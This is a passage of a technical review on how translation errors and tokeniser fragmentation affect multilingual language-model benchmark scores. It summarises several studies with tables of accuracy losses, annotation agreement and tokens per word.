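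*MultiLoKo* also compares questions written in a language with questions translated into it from English. GPT-4o's scores on the two sets differed by up to 22 points in one direction and 14 in the other, depending on the language, although the average difference was close to zero. The order of languages by difficulty also changed, with a rank correlation between the two orders of 0.45 to 0.88 for individual models. A developer who relied on translated English questions could therefore pick the wrong languages to improve. These differences do not measure translation errors, however, because the two sets of questions are about different subjects.

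Translating questions into English can also lower scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score fell by 6.1 points when it was asked the locally written questions in English instead of the original language. Llama 3.1 405B lost 6.4 points, while Mixtral 8x22B gained 2.2. For the stronger models, the benefit of working in English did not make up for the harm from asking about local facts in a foreign language.

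### Filled templates and whole sentences

Tests of factual knowledge often use templates. The evaluator translates "[X] was born in [Y]" once and then inserts thousands of names. This saves work, but the resulting sentences are often ungrammatical. Russian past-tense verbs agree with the subject's gender, so a template with a masculine verb is wrong for the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya.

MLAMA, a benchmark of this kind in 53 languages, has been in use since 2021. Its creators reported that correcting the templates by hand in German, Hindi and Japanese had little effect. Semenov and Sennrich (2025) re-examined the question in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, using Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. They gave the model the beginning of each sentence and checked whether it ranked the right ending above about 50 wrong ones. They compared the templates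 with whole sentences from Google Translate and, for the four Slavic languages, from GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the percentage of facts for which the right ending ranked first.

| Language | Template | GPT-4o-mini | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2 | 54.5 | 58.6 |
| Czech | 57.9 | 61.5 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian | 48.8 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| Croatian | 70.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Danish | 56.8 | – | 64.0 |
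| Spanish | 72.5 | – | 72.5 |
| Vietnamese | 58.7 | – | 76.5 |
| Indonesian | 54.7 | – | 78.6 |
| Chinese | 2.0 | – | 5.9 |

Scores rose with Google Translate in seven of the nine languages, only partly because the grammar was better. Google Translate also sometimes added a word for the kind of thing a name refers to, which helps when a film title such as *The Pianist* is also an ordinary phrase. GPT-4o-mini had to use the same names as the templates, so its sentences better isolate the effect of fluency. They changed scores less, from a gain of 3.6 points in Czech to a loss of 5.4 in Croatian.

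The largest gains were in Indonesian and Vietnamese, whose words inflect very little. Semenov and Sennrich attribute these gains mainly to more appropriate translations of the relation between the two names. The gains also did not follow the amount of training text in each language. Danish and Croatian each made up 0.01% to 0.02% of Llama-2's training data, but Danish gained seven points and Croatian none.

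Some of the templates were wrong. The Czech template for "The capital of [X] is [Y]" used *kapitál*, which means money, instead of *hlavní město*. With the Google translation, the share of correct capitals that the model ranked first rose from 52% to 89%. In the opposite task, naming the country from its capital, the share of correct answers ranked first rose only from 79% to 83%. Most of the 27-point gap between the two tasks in the template results came from one mistranslated word, but an evaluator who had seen only those results might have concluded that the model knew these facts in one direction and not the other, a known weakness of language models.

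Templates can also affect which answers count as correct. MLAMA accepts only the dictionary form of a name, although a Slavic sentence may need a different case ending. For relations where the answer should inflect, the model ranked the inflected form about six to eight places higher on average than the dictionary form, even when the prompt was a template. A benchmark that accepts only the dictionary form will therefore mark some correct answers as wrong.

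### Translating the question and options together

The translated parts of a multiple-choice question can each be fluent but not fit together. Winogrande is a benchmark in which the model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two nouns. In one item, people worry that wine will ruin a bed and a blanket, but one of them is not ruined. An existing Ukrainian translation gives the verb a neuter ending. The word for bed, *lizhko*, is neuter and the word for blanket, *kovdra*, is feminine, so the verb ending reveals the answer.

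Yukhymenko and colleagues avoided this by printing all the possible verb endings in brackets, which removes the clue but makes the sentence less natural. Translating the question and options in one request provides the context needed to detect such problems, but the translator also needs information about what the item is meant to test.

Separate translation can also damage the options. In MMLU, "Only I" can mean that only statement I is true. Yukhymenko and colleagues found a Ukrainian translation in which the Roman numeral had become the pronoun "I", so the option read "only me".

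### Marking errors by span, type and severity

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that professional translators use, an annotator highlights each faulty stretch of text, called a span, names the type of error and rates its severity. This is more specific than a single quality score, which does not show where the errors are or whether they affect the answer. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) applied a shortened version of MQM to EU20, a set of five benchmarks that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages.

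Their scheme divides errors into two groups. Accuracy errors concern meaning and include mistranslations, omissions, additions and words left in English. Fluency and style errors include bad grammar, misspellings, inconsistent terms and awkward phrasing. A major error changes the meaning or could mislead the reader, while a minor one leaves the meaning largely intact.

Suppose a system translates "What do plants need to make food?" as *¿Qué necesitan las plantas para hacer la comida?*, which sounds as if the plants were cooking a meal. The annotator would highlight *hacer la comida* and label it a major mistranslation. The error could affect the score because it makes the answer option "salt" more plausible.

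Some changes of meaning do not affect the answer. Thellmann and colleagues found the first five errors in the table, and Yukhymenko and colleagues found the last one.

| English | Translation | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong", in a question about morality | French *Faux*, "false" | A moral judgement becomes a factual one |
| "600 C.E.–1450 C.E." | French for 600 to 1450 B.C.E. | The question is about a different period |
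| "2 miles", in a maths problem | Danish for 3 km | The expected answer may no longer be right |
| "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong", as two options | The same Slovene text for both | The two options are identical |
| Santa's "elves", in a maths problem | Estonian *tontu*, ghosts or goblins | The calculation stays the same |
| "parental care for offspring" | Ukrainian with the wrong preposition | The phrase is unnatural but understandable |

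In the first case, a model that answered the English question correctly got the French one wrong. That is poor evidence that the model reasons worse about morality in French, because the French question no longer asks for a moral judgement. But a model that fails because of the wrong Ukrainian preposition does have trouble with imperfect Ukrainian, which users may also write.

An annotator also has to distinguish translation errors from flaws in the source. One English science question has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "terrestrial planets", and the German translation repeats the mistake, which doesn't count as a translation error. Nor does it count as an error when the Danish translation of another question improves the clumsy English phrase "rate of speed".

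To see whether software can do this work, Thellmann and colleagues had one professional annotator for each of nine languages mark 25 items. They compared these annotations with those from four language models and xCOMET-XXL, a program that assesses translation quality. They counted two spans as a match if the overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter one. For example, spans of 60 and 40 characters that share 34 characters match, because 34 is 85% of 40.

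On this measure, GPT-5.2 agreed most closely with the professionals, with an average F1 of 0.55. xCOMET-XXL scored 0.28, Mistral Large 0.23, GPT-4o-mini 0.15 and Llama 4 Scout 0.13. GPT-5.2's agreement ranged from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovene, though 25 items per language are too few for a reliable ranking. The professionals marked about six spans per item, GPT-5.2 about three and Llama 4 Scout just over one, so the language models missed many errors that a professional would mark.

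Some of the disagreement is only about where an error begins and ends. On another set of sentences with one known error each, Mistral Large's F1 for accuracy errors rose from 0.34 to 0.60 when its spans could extend up to three tokens beyond the error on either side.

F1 scores were much higher for deciding whether an item contains any error at all (0.95 for GPT-5.2 and 0.63 for Llama 4), but F1 can be high simply because errors are common. If 90% of items contain an error, an annotator that flags every item also scores about 0.95. The five automatic annotators barely agreed on which items contained errors, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.04 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Each language had only one professional, so we also can't tell how closely two professionals would have agreed.

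### The cost of an annotated error

Researchers found problems in translated benchmarks well before these annotations existed, and Thellmann and colleagues cite two examples. In 2020, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre showed that the style of translated text can bias XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2024, Plaza and colleagues reported that mistranslations in a Spanish version of MMLU reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 6% to 13%, and linked up to 60% of its failures to translation errors. Both studies relied on manual inspection of small samples.

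Thellmann and colleagues estimated the effect of translation errors on a larger scale, using 651 item-language pairs, each a question in one target language, from MMLU, the science benchmark ARC and the maths benchmark GSM8K. Eight open models with 5.6 to 111 billion parameters gave 4,993 answers to the translated questions and also answered the English originals. The same four language models and xCOMET-XXL annotated the translations, and GPT-5.2 also marked flaws in the English source text.

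They analysed the answers with logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors affect the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Their main model was

P(correct in translation) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

T is 1 if the annotator found at least one translation error and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the English text has a source flaw, and E is 1 if the same model answered the English question correctly. C adjusts for the language, the benchmark and the model being tested, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The regression includes E because difficult questions may also be difficult to translate. Without E, we could attribute failures to the translation that would have happened in English too.

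The next table shows the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a translation contains an annotated error. The last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly in English.

| Annotator | All items | Items solved in English |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −5.6 | −6.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6.7 | −9.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.8 | −9.0 |
| Llama 4 | −7.5 | −10.7 |
| xCOMET-XXL | −4.6 | −6.2 |

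With the four language models as annotators, the loss is therefore about 6 to 8 points overall and 6 to 11 points for items solved in English. These estimates are quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's overall figure runs from 3.1 to 10.6 points, and the one for xCOMET-XXL just reaches zero. Source flaws were associated with a smaller loss of about 3.5 to 3.8 points, but those intervals all include zero. Leaving source flaws out of the regression changed the estimated loss from translation errors by only a few tenths of a point.

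These are averages, and the loss also depends on how likely the model was to be right without the error. With GPT-5.2's annotations, an error multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.67. A 60% chance of a correct answer means odds of 1.5 to 1, which the error reduces to about 1 to 1, or 50%. A 90% chance falls only to about 86%.

The severity of an error must also matter. Thellmann and colleagues recorded it but did not use it in this regression, which treats a misspelling and a missing "not" alike. An average loss of 6.76 points could mean that every item with an error becomes slightly harder, or that a quarter of those items lose 27 points each and the rest lose nothing. In the second case, an evaluator would gain most of the benefit by correcting only the serious errors.

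To find the effect on a whole benchmark, they multiplied the share of observations with an error by the loss per error. GPT-5.2 found errors in 63% of observations, so

0.63 × 6.76 ≈ 4.3 points

Among questions solved in English, the same calculation gives 0.62 × 8.98, or about 5.6 points. The models answered 73.0% of the English questions correctly and 58.9% of the translated ones, a gap of 14.1 points. Even if the whole 4.3-point estimate is causal, translation errors explain less than a third of that gap.

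The true figure may be lower than 4.3 points. Thellmann and colleagues also used their fitted regression to predict each model's score if no translation contained an error. With GPT-5.2's annotations, the predicted gains were 2.0 to 2.5 points, and every confidence interval included zero. With Mistral Large's annotations, they were 3.6 to 4.6 points. This calculation and the earlier one both estimate the benefit of removing all the errors, so they should give similar results. Their disagreement when using GPT-5.2's annotations is a reason to treat 4.3 points as a rough figure.

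Like faulty rewordings, translation errors of this size can inflate prompt sensitivity. Suppose an evaluator translates two wordings of each question separately, and each translation has an independent 63% chance of containing an error. In about 47% of pairs, only one wording would then have an error. If an error lowers the score by 6.76 points, this would create about three percentage points of disagreement between the wordings, even for a model that otherwise answers both alike. The real effect is probably smaller because errors are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, the translator may get a difficult term wrong in both wordings.

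### Why model rankings barely move

When Thellmann and colleagues predicted how the eight models would score without translation errors, the ranking hardly changed, and its correlation with the observed ranking was above 0.99. This is probably because all the models receive the same faulty questions, so their scores fall by similar amounts.

However, the regression almost guarantees this result. It uses one value of β₁ for all eight models, so an error reduces each model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor. If some models were much better than others at guessing what a faulty question meant, the regression could not show it.

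*MultiLoKo* provides better evidence, because it tested models on both human and machine translations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Only three pairs of neighbouring models changed places, and their scores were not statistically different to begin with. Average losses ranged from 0.4 to 5.8 points, but most models were too far apart for this to change their order. Replacing locally written questions with translated English ones did not change the ranking.

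Machine translation may therefore be good enough for choosing between models whose scores are well apart. It is less suitable for comparing languages, because errors can be much more frequent in one language than in another. The rank correlation between language difficulty under human and machine translation was 0.88 overall, but only 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B. Some languages shifted by up to 12 points on average across models.

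### Correcting the errors and testing again

The regression cannot prove that the translation errors caused the lower scores. Long and technical questions give a translator more chances to make a mistake, and they may also be harder to answer in any language other than English. Controlling for whether the model solved the English version removes only part of this problem, because E has the same value whether the model answered easily or by luck. The automatic annotations are also imperfect, and random mistakes in them would tend to shrink the estimated effect.

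A better test is to correct the errors and give the questions to the same models again. Peter and colleagues came close to this with MGSM. When most of a group of strong models failed a translated problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslated it and checked that the new version kept all the relevant facts. The researchers then tested whether models could now solve it. If not, they repeated the process or, if the English original was ambiguous, rewrote it.

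For GPT-5 in French, correcting the questions added 8.4 points on top of the gain from the better parser. Accuracy reached 98.4%, compared with 99.6% in English. The gap between the best and worst languages shrank to 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some models still had a large gap. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili after both corrections.

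French was the most extreme case, but some of its 8.4-point gain comes from fixing flaws in the source, because Peter and colleagues also clarified 22 of the 250 English questions. The procedure also favours high scores. A new translation passes only when models can solve it, so one that made a problem easier than the original would pass too.

The method misses errors that don't stop models from answering correctly. One German problem has "Thursday" where the English has "Tuesday", but most models inferred the intended day and answered correctly. The researchers found the mistake only by reading the text. An evaluator who checks only failed questions will therefore overlook many errors that don't lower scores, including any that give away the answer.

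### A current translation pipeline

Yukhymenko and colleagues try to prevent errors during translation. Their automated pipeline keeps each question together with its options, and its instructions can include examples of difficulties in the target language. They used it to translate MMLU, ARC, Winogrande and HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a text) into Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Slovak, Romanian, Lithuanian, Estonian, Turkish and Greek.

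The user can choose between four methods. In the simplest, a language model translates the text once and, if the user wishes, checks the result in a new conversation. In Best-of-N, the model writes several translations, scores each from 1 to 10 and keeps the best. Universal Self-Improvement (USI) combines the strongest parts of several translations into a new one. Translation Ranking (T-RANK) has the model rank the translations against one another and then correct the top-ranked one.

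T-RANK guards against position bias, a model's tendency to favour options in certain places on a list. With five candidate translations, it ranks them five times, changing the order so that every candidate appears once in every position. The model is then given all five again when it corrects the winner. This takes 11 requests per item, compared with six for USI.

The bias remained in the Ukrainian translation of MMLU, where the candidate in second position received an average rank of 2.06 and the one in fifth position 3.93. Without bias, both averages would be about 3. Rotation gives every candidate a turn in the favoured position, so a constant preference should largely cancel out, although the preference still makes each round less informative.

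The extra work improved translation quality slightly. On WMT24++, a standard machine translation test, GPT-4o-mini's English-to-Ukrainian score rose from 0.827 to 0.843 with USI and 0.845 with T-RANK. These scores come from COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. A simple self-check lowered the score to 0.821, perhaps because a model told to look for errors may "correct" text that was already right. On whole MMLU items, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the T-RANK version above the Global-MMLU version in 62% of Ukrainian comparisons and below it in 14%, with the rest tied.

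Yukhymenko and colleagues then tested four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on the old and new translations. Average scores rose by 3.4 points on Winogrande, 2.4 on ARC, 1.6 on HellaSwag and 0.9 on MMLU. The gains cannot be credited to any one part of the pipeline, because the older translations came from different systems, some of which translated questions and options separately. T-RANK produced only the MMLU translations into Ukrainian, Slovak, Romanian and Bulgarian, and USI produced the rest.

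A translation that reveals the answer can also raise scores, so a higher score does not prove that a translation is better. In Ukrainian, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy was 3.9 points lower on the new version of Winogrande than on the old one, while the other three models gained between 2.3 and 5.5 points. Gemma's accuracy may have fallen because the new version removed grammatical clues to the answer, but the study did not test this. The evidence for an improvement is stronger in Greek. Three of the four models scored between 52% and 53% on the old translation, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and all four gained at least five points on the new one.

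In Bulgarian, all four models scored 1.1 to 3.1 points higher on the pipeline's translations of ARC and HellaSwag than on earlier versions made with the help of professional translators. On Winogrande, all four scored 0.7 to 3.5 points lower, and on MMLU three of the four scored lower. Yukhymenko and colleagues accept that some benchmarks and languages still need human translators. Winogrande, where a single word ending can give away the answer, appears to be one of those benchmarks.

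## Checking how the tokeniser splits each language

A tokeniser can split even a flawless translation into smaller pieces than the English original. An evaluator can measure this with only the tokeniser and some translated text. It is much harder to tell whether the smaller pieces lower accuracy or make answers more sensitive to wording, because the languages that tokenisers split most finely also tend to have little training text.

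### Counting tokens on parallel text

The evaluator starts with parallel text, meaning the same sentences in every language, so that differences in subject or style don't affect the count. Researchers often use FLORES-200, a collection of sentences that professionals translated into about 200 languages. The evaluator runs the sentences through the tokeniser of the model under test, leaves out any special markers that the software adds, and counts the tokens and words. Besides fragmentation, these counts give a second measure, parity, which compares a language L with English:

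parity(L) = tokens in L / tokens in English

Suppose 100 sentences contain 2,000 words in English and 1,500 in Turkish, and the tokeniser turns them into 2,600 English tokens and 3,600 Turkish ones. Fragmentation is 1.3 tokens per word in English and 2.4 in Turkish, and the parity of Turkish with English is about 1.38 (3,600 / 2,600).

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues reported that the same text could take about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia and colleagues showed that year that speakers of languages the tokeniser splits more finely also pay more to use commercial models, which charge by the token.

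*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 tokenisers on 10,000 parallel samples from FLORES-200. The table gives tokens per word for five of them, with parity in brackets. GPT-2's tokeniser dates from 2019 and the others from 2024 or 2025.

| Language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 | GPT-4o | Gemma 2 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.28 |
| Italian | 1.99 (2.02) | 1.81 (1.62) | 1.71 (1.47) | 1.54 (1.33) | 1.83 (1.64) |
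| Turkish | 3.20 (2.45) | 2.38 (1.39) | 2.33 (1.43) | 2.23 (1.39) | 2.58 (1.63) |
| Farsi | 4.91 (5.35) | 1.94 (1.52) | 1.93 (1.55) | 1.83 (1.45) | 2.45 (2.63) |
| Chinese | 3.54 (3.21) | 1.49 (1.29) | 1.44 (1.27) | 1.28 (1.09) | 1.21 (1.02) |

Token counts vary much less across these languages with the newer tokenisers than with GPT-2's, but the newer tokenisers still differ from one another, so an evaluator can't reuse figures from another model's tokeniser. Qwen 3's tokeniser uses about as many tokens for Chinese as for English, and 2.6 times as many for Farsi as for English.

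Tokenisers split some languages much more finely than these five. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) found in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that Qwen 3's tokeniser splits text in nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian, almost into single characters.

An average can also hide how unevenly words are split. A fragmentation of 2 could mean that every word takes two tokens, or that a quarter of the words take five and the rest take one. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore also report the share of words that take more than one token. For GPT-4o's tokeniser, that share is 20% in English, 32% in Chinese, 52% in Italian, 57% in Farsi and 71% in Turkish.

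### Where tokens per word misleads

Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words. A program that counts words by looking for spaces would treat a whole Chinese sentence as one word and report dozens of tokens per word. Altıntaş and colleagues avoided this by using a word segmenter, a program that decides where words begin and end, for each language. However, segmenters can split the same text differently. One might count the Chinese name of Peking University as one word and another as two (Peking and university), which would halve its tokens per word even though the tokens are the same.

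Languages with long words cause the opposite problem. The Turkish phrase *2 saatteki dakika sayısı* ("the number of minutes in 2 hours") has four words where the English has seven. Even if a tokeniser used seven tokens for each, fragmentation would be 1.75 in Turkish and 1 in English. German compounds such as *Krankenversicherungskarte* (health insurance card) have the same effect. With Gemma 2's tokeniser, a Turkish word takes nearly twice as many tokens as an English one, but a Turkish text takes only 39% more.

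Parity is therefore the better measure for comparing languages, although a wordy translation will raise it. The published figures are also only approximate, so small differences in the table mean little. The two measures should differ only by the ratio of Turkish words to English words, which depends on the text and not on the tokeniser. But the figures imply a ratio of 0.74 for Llama 3.2's tokeniser and 1.00 for GPT-2's, so the counts or averages behind the two measures must differ.

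Neither measure shows whether the boundaries fall in useful places. *Saatteki* counts as two tokens whether it is split into *saat* (hour) and *teki*, which keeps the root whole, or into *sa* and *atteki*, which breaks it. A high number of tokens per word also does not necessarily mean that a tokeniser puts a language at an unfair disadvantage. ByT5's tokeniser, which makes every byte a token, uses 6.5 tokens per Turkish word but only 12% more tokens for Turkish text than for English.

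### Fragmentation and accuracy in African languages

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested whether models do worse in languages that their tokenisers split more finely. They used AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that professionals translated into 16 African languages. The questions cover elementary maths, global facts, geography, microeconomics and international law. They ran 11 models from 2024 and 2025, but left o1 out of the analysis of fragmentation because OpenAI does not publish that model's tokeniser.

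For each of the 50 combinations of model and subject, they fitted a straight line through the languages:

accuracy = a + b × fragmentation

The slope b was negative in all 50 cases. The steepest was −0.185, for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, where each extra token per word went with an 18.5-point drop in accuracy. In that case, fragmentation accounted for 48% of the variance between languages. At the other extreme, DeepSeek R1's slope on global facts was −0.002, indistinguishable from zero. Of the 50 slopes, 24 were statistically significant on their own, and 12 remained so after correcting for the number of tests, none of them for global facts.

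All 50 regressions have negative slopes, but they use the same languages and questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 50 independent results would be. A single language with both high fragmentation and unusually poor translations could lower all 50 slopes.

The more serious problem is that a language that is rare in the tokeniser's sample, and so finely split, is usually rare in the model's training text too. Accuracy would then fall as fragmentation rises even if fine splitting did no harm. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separate the effect of fragmentation from that of scarce training text.

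Their own results show that training can matter a great deal even when fragmentation hardly changes. DeepSeek developed R1 and V3 from the same base model, but trained R1 further to reason through problems. Averaged over the five subjects, V3 scored 34.4 points lower in the African languages than in English, while R1 scored 22.9 points lower. Fragmentation cannot explain the difference between the two models, though it may still contribute to each model's large gap between English and the African languages.

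Researchers can isolate the tokeniser's effect by giving a model the same text split in different ways, as Ghosh and Jyothi did, or by training models that differ only in their tokenisers, as Altıntaş and colleagues did.

### Changing only the split

Models seem to tolerate unusual splits well in English. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that instruction-tuned models kept most of their accuracy when given English text in a non-canonical tokenisation, which is any split other than the tokeniser's default. Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether this holds in 27 languages.

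Their program represents all the possible splits of a text as paths through a network. Each position in the text is a point, and each token in the vocabulary that fits between two positions is a link. The program then picks a path at random, with every complete split equally likely. The researchers re-split the whole prompt, including the instruction and the answer options, except for the system prompt and special tokens. They repeated this with five random seeds and averaged the results. They also tried splitting everything into single characters.

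The table shows how much accuracy three open models lost, as a percentage of their accuracy with the default split. The scores are averages over languages, but not every task covers all 27.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (maths) | 27.5 | 19.9 | 7.9 |
| MLQA (finding answers in a text) | 24.4 | 12.0 | 14.7 |
| Global-MMLU-Lite (exam questions) | 20.4 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
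| Multi-ARC (science questions) | 24.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Multi-HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 25.8 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 20.2 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Average | 23.8 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| Average with single characters | 41.0 | 16.1 | 20.9 |

Llama's average accuracy was 63.9% with the default split, so a relative loss of 23.8% lowers it to roughly 49%. The text was identical in every condition, so the losses can only come from the token sequence. The losses vary too much between models for a single figure to describe the effect of an unusual split.

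Some of the loss may come from models failing to follow the answer format. The system prompt for the multiple-choice tasks asked for a single letter and no explanation. Qwen3-4B often failed to do this even with the default split, and its scores on two of these tasks rose by more than a quarter with random splits, so those two scores are useless as a measure of robustness. On MLQA, where the model writes a short answer, the loss shrank with model size, from 14.6% for Qwen3-4B to 12.0% at eight billion parameters and 10.8% at 14 billion.

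Random splits are also usually longer than the default one, and the extra length could explain the drop in accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated Multi-ARC with random splits at most 5% longer than the default. Accuracy barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) or Chinese (86.9% to 86.7%) and rose slightly in French. It fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic.

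They conclude that the losses largely persist at equal length, but the average loss shrinks by more than half. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 2.8 points over the 24 languages in this test, compared with 6.5 points with unrestricted random splits. Moving the token boundaries therefore does some harm by itself. Length doesn't necessarily explain the rest of the loss, because a split that is almost as short as the default also keeps more of the default tokens.

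None of these losses directly affects ordinary users. Someone who types a question in Hungarian always gets the default split, which is the kind the model saw throughout its training. Non-canonical splits arise mainly when developers replace or prune a tokeniser after training, or when an attacker chooses the tokens. Geh and colleagues showed in 2025 that such attacks can get harmful English requests past a model's safety training. The experiment measures how closely a model depends on its tokeniser, not how often it makes mistakes in ordinary use.

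### Whether finely split languages lose more

Ghosh and Jyothi also report that languages with higher fragmentation are significantly more sensitive to unusual splits. The regression they offer as evidence compares questions within a language, however, and not one language with another. For Multi-ARC, they fitted a logistic regression like that of Thellmann and colleagues:

P(correct with a random split) = σ(a + β₁C + β₂F)

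Here C is 1 if the model answered correctly with the default split, and F is the question's fragmentation under that split. In English β₂ was −1.11 (p = 0.021), so an increase of 0.1 tokens per word lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 10%. The coefficient was similar in Chinese (−0.97) but close to zero in Italian (−0.15) and Basque (−0.14). Questions with rare words may be both split into more tokens per word and harder to answer, and including C only partly adjusts for that.

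Comparisons between languages give mixed results. English held up better than most languages as the splits became finer, which fits the claim. But Dutch, which has plenty of text available for training, lost much more than French or Russian in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

Another test used the models' internal vectors to find a sentence's translation among many candidates. The European languages with the most resources had the best scores with the default split but also some of the largest losses. Chinese, Japanese and Korean lost less, and Thai was the most sensitive. The type of script and the task matter as well as fragmentation.

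The nine languages that Qwen's tokeniser splits almost into characters are missing from the main analysis. They are Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. Llama does not officially support them, and Qwen's tokeniser leaves few alternative splits to test. It allows a typical Gujarati sentence only about 13 splits, against roughly 10⁶⁰ with Gemma's tokeniser. (Nepali does appear in the test with splits of similar length.)

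An appendix gives Multi-ARC results for seven of the nine languages left out of the main analysis. These figures give an average loss of 9.1% for Qwen3-8B and 14.1% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 8.5% and 9.9% in the main analysis. Leaving the languages out therefore made Gemma look somewhat more robust than it is. The losses could have been larger if the models had started from higher scores. Qwen's accuracy in Tamil, for example, was 36.1% with the default split, which left little room to fall before reaching the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

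Re-splitting the text cannot reveal any harm from fine splitting in these languages if the default split is already close to single characters, because the default score includes that harm. Qwen3-8B scored 42.7% in Telugu with the default split and 41.0% with random ones, but this small loss does not show that the tokeniser works well for Telugu.

### Training on several splits

Ghosh and Jyothi tried to reduce the losses by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions from Multi-ARC. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. In the most successful version, each question appeared 30 times, in three groups of ten. Each group contained the default split, a split into single characters, and eight random splits, one from each of eight length ranges between one and three times the default.

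The table compares this version with the untrained model and with 30 copies of the default split. The scores are accuracies averaged over all languages.

| Training | Default split | Random splits | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 copies, default split only | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies, varied splits | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Training on English alone also raised accuracy in the other languages, and varied splits helped more than identical copies. But repeating the default split provided 2.9 of the 3.5 points gained on ordinary prompts, perhaps because the model got more practice with this kind of question.

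Ghosh and Jyothi describe the method as an effective remedy for sensitivity to tokenisation, but the relative loss was no smaller after training than before. The gap between default and random splits grew slightly, from 6.5 to 7.0 percentage points. Training on identical copies increased sensitivity, and varying the splits prevented most of that increase. The method may help a developer who wants higher scores, but the evidence that it makes a model less dependent on its tokeniser is weak and comes from one benchmark.

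### One changed letter in Turkish

Users change how the tokeniser splits their text whenever they change the wording or spelling, even though they don't choose the split themselves. In the Turkish phrase *2 saatteki dakika sayısı* ("the number of minutes in 2 hours"), the suffix *-te* means "in". It is usually *-de*, but becomes *-te* after certain consonants, including the *t* of *saat*. Any Turkish reader would understand the small misspelling *saatdeki*, but it changes how the tokeniser splits the word.

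Altıntaş and colleagues use this example to show how a one-letter difference can change the way a word is split into tokens. They trained 14 models of about one billion parameters each, with the same architecture, training data and starting values but different tokenisers. Their benchmark has 40 simple English questions, which native speakers translated into Turkish, Italian, Farsi and Chinese and then altered in ways realistic for each language. The table shows how seven tokenisers split the correct and incorrect words. The last three columns give the percentage of accuracy that each model lost across all the benchmark's grammatical errors, and a negative number means accuracy rose.

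| Tokeniser | *saatteki* | *saatdeki* | English | Turkish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | sa · atte · ki | saat · de · ki | 5 | 29 | 7 |
| XGLM | saat · teki | saat · deki | 3 | 23 | −2 |
| Qwen 3 | sa · atte · ki | sa · at · de · ki | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 | sa · atte · ki | sa · at · deki | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | s · aat · te · ki | s · aat · de · ki | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| TokenMonster | sa · at · tek · i | sa · a · td · ek · i | 6 | 3 | −3 |
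| ByT5 | one per byte | one per byte | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Average of all 14 | | | 4 | 13 | 0 |

Gemma 2's tokeniser keeps *saat* whole only in the incorrect word, so it splits that word more sensibly than the correct one. The model with this tokeniser also lost the most accuracy in Turkish, but boundary changes in a single word predict the overall losses poorly. XGLM's tokeniser puts the boundary in the same place in both words, and its model lost 23%. TokenMonster's tokeniser breaks the incorrect word into five pieces that cut across the root, but its model lost only 3%.

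Spelling mistakes had a similar effect, causing average losses of 14% in English, 22% in Turkish and 9% in Italian. The Turkish losses ranged from 4% for the model with TokenMonster's tokeniser to 41% for the one with mBERT's. Losses were smaller in Italian than in English for both kinds of error, so the results do not support a general rule that errors do more harm in languages other than English.

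Lower fragmentation did not protect the models either. Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between their measures of splitting and performance on the benchmark. For Turkish spelling errors, the correlation between tokens per word and loss in their published figures is about −0.6, so models whose tokenisers split Turkish more finely tended to lose less. The correlation weakens to about −0.3 without ByT5 and TokenMonster, which work in unusual ways. Fourteen tokenisers are too few to prove much, but the result does not fit the idea that finer splitting makes a model more fragile.

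The design isolates the tokeniser's effect only when it compares models on the same altered questions, as it does for the Gemma 2 tokeniser (29%) and the GPT-4o tokeniser (5%) in Turkish. The gap between Turkish and English may also reflect the errors themselves, because a Turkish suffix error and an English preposition error may obscure the question to different degrees.

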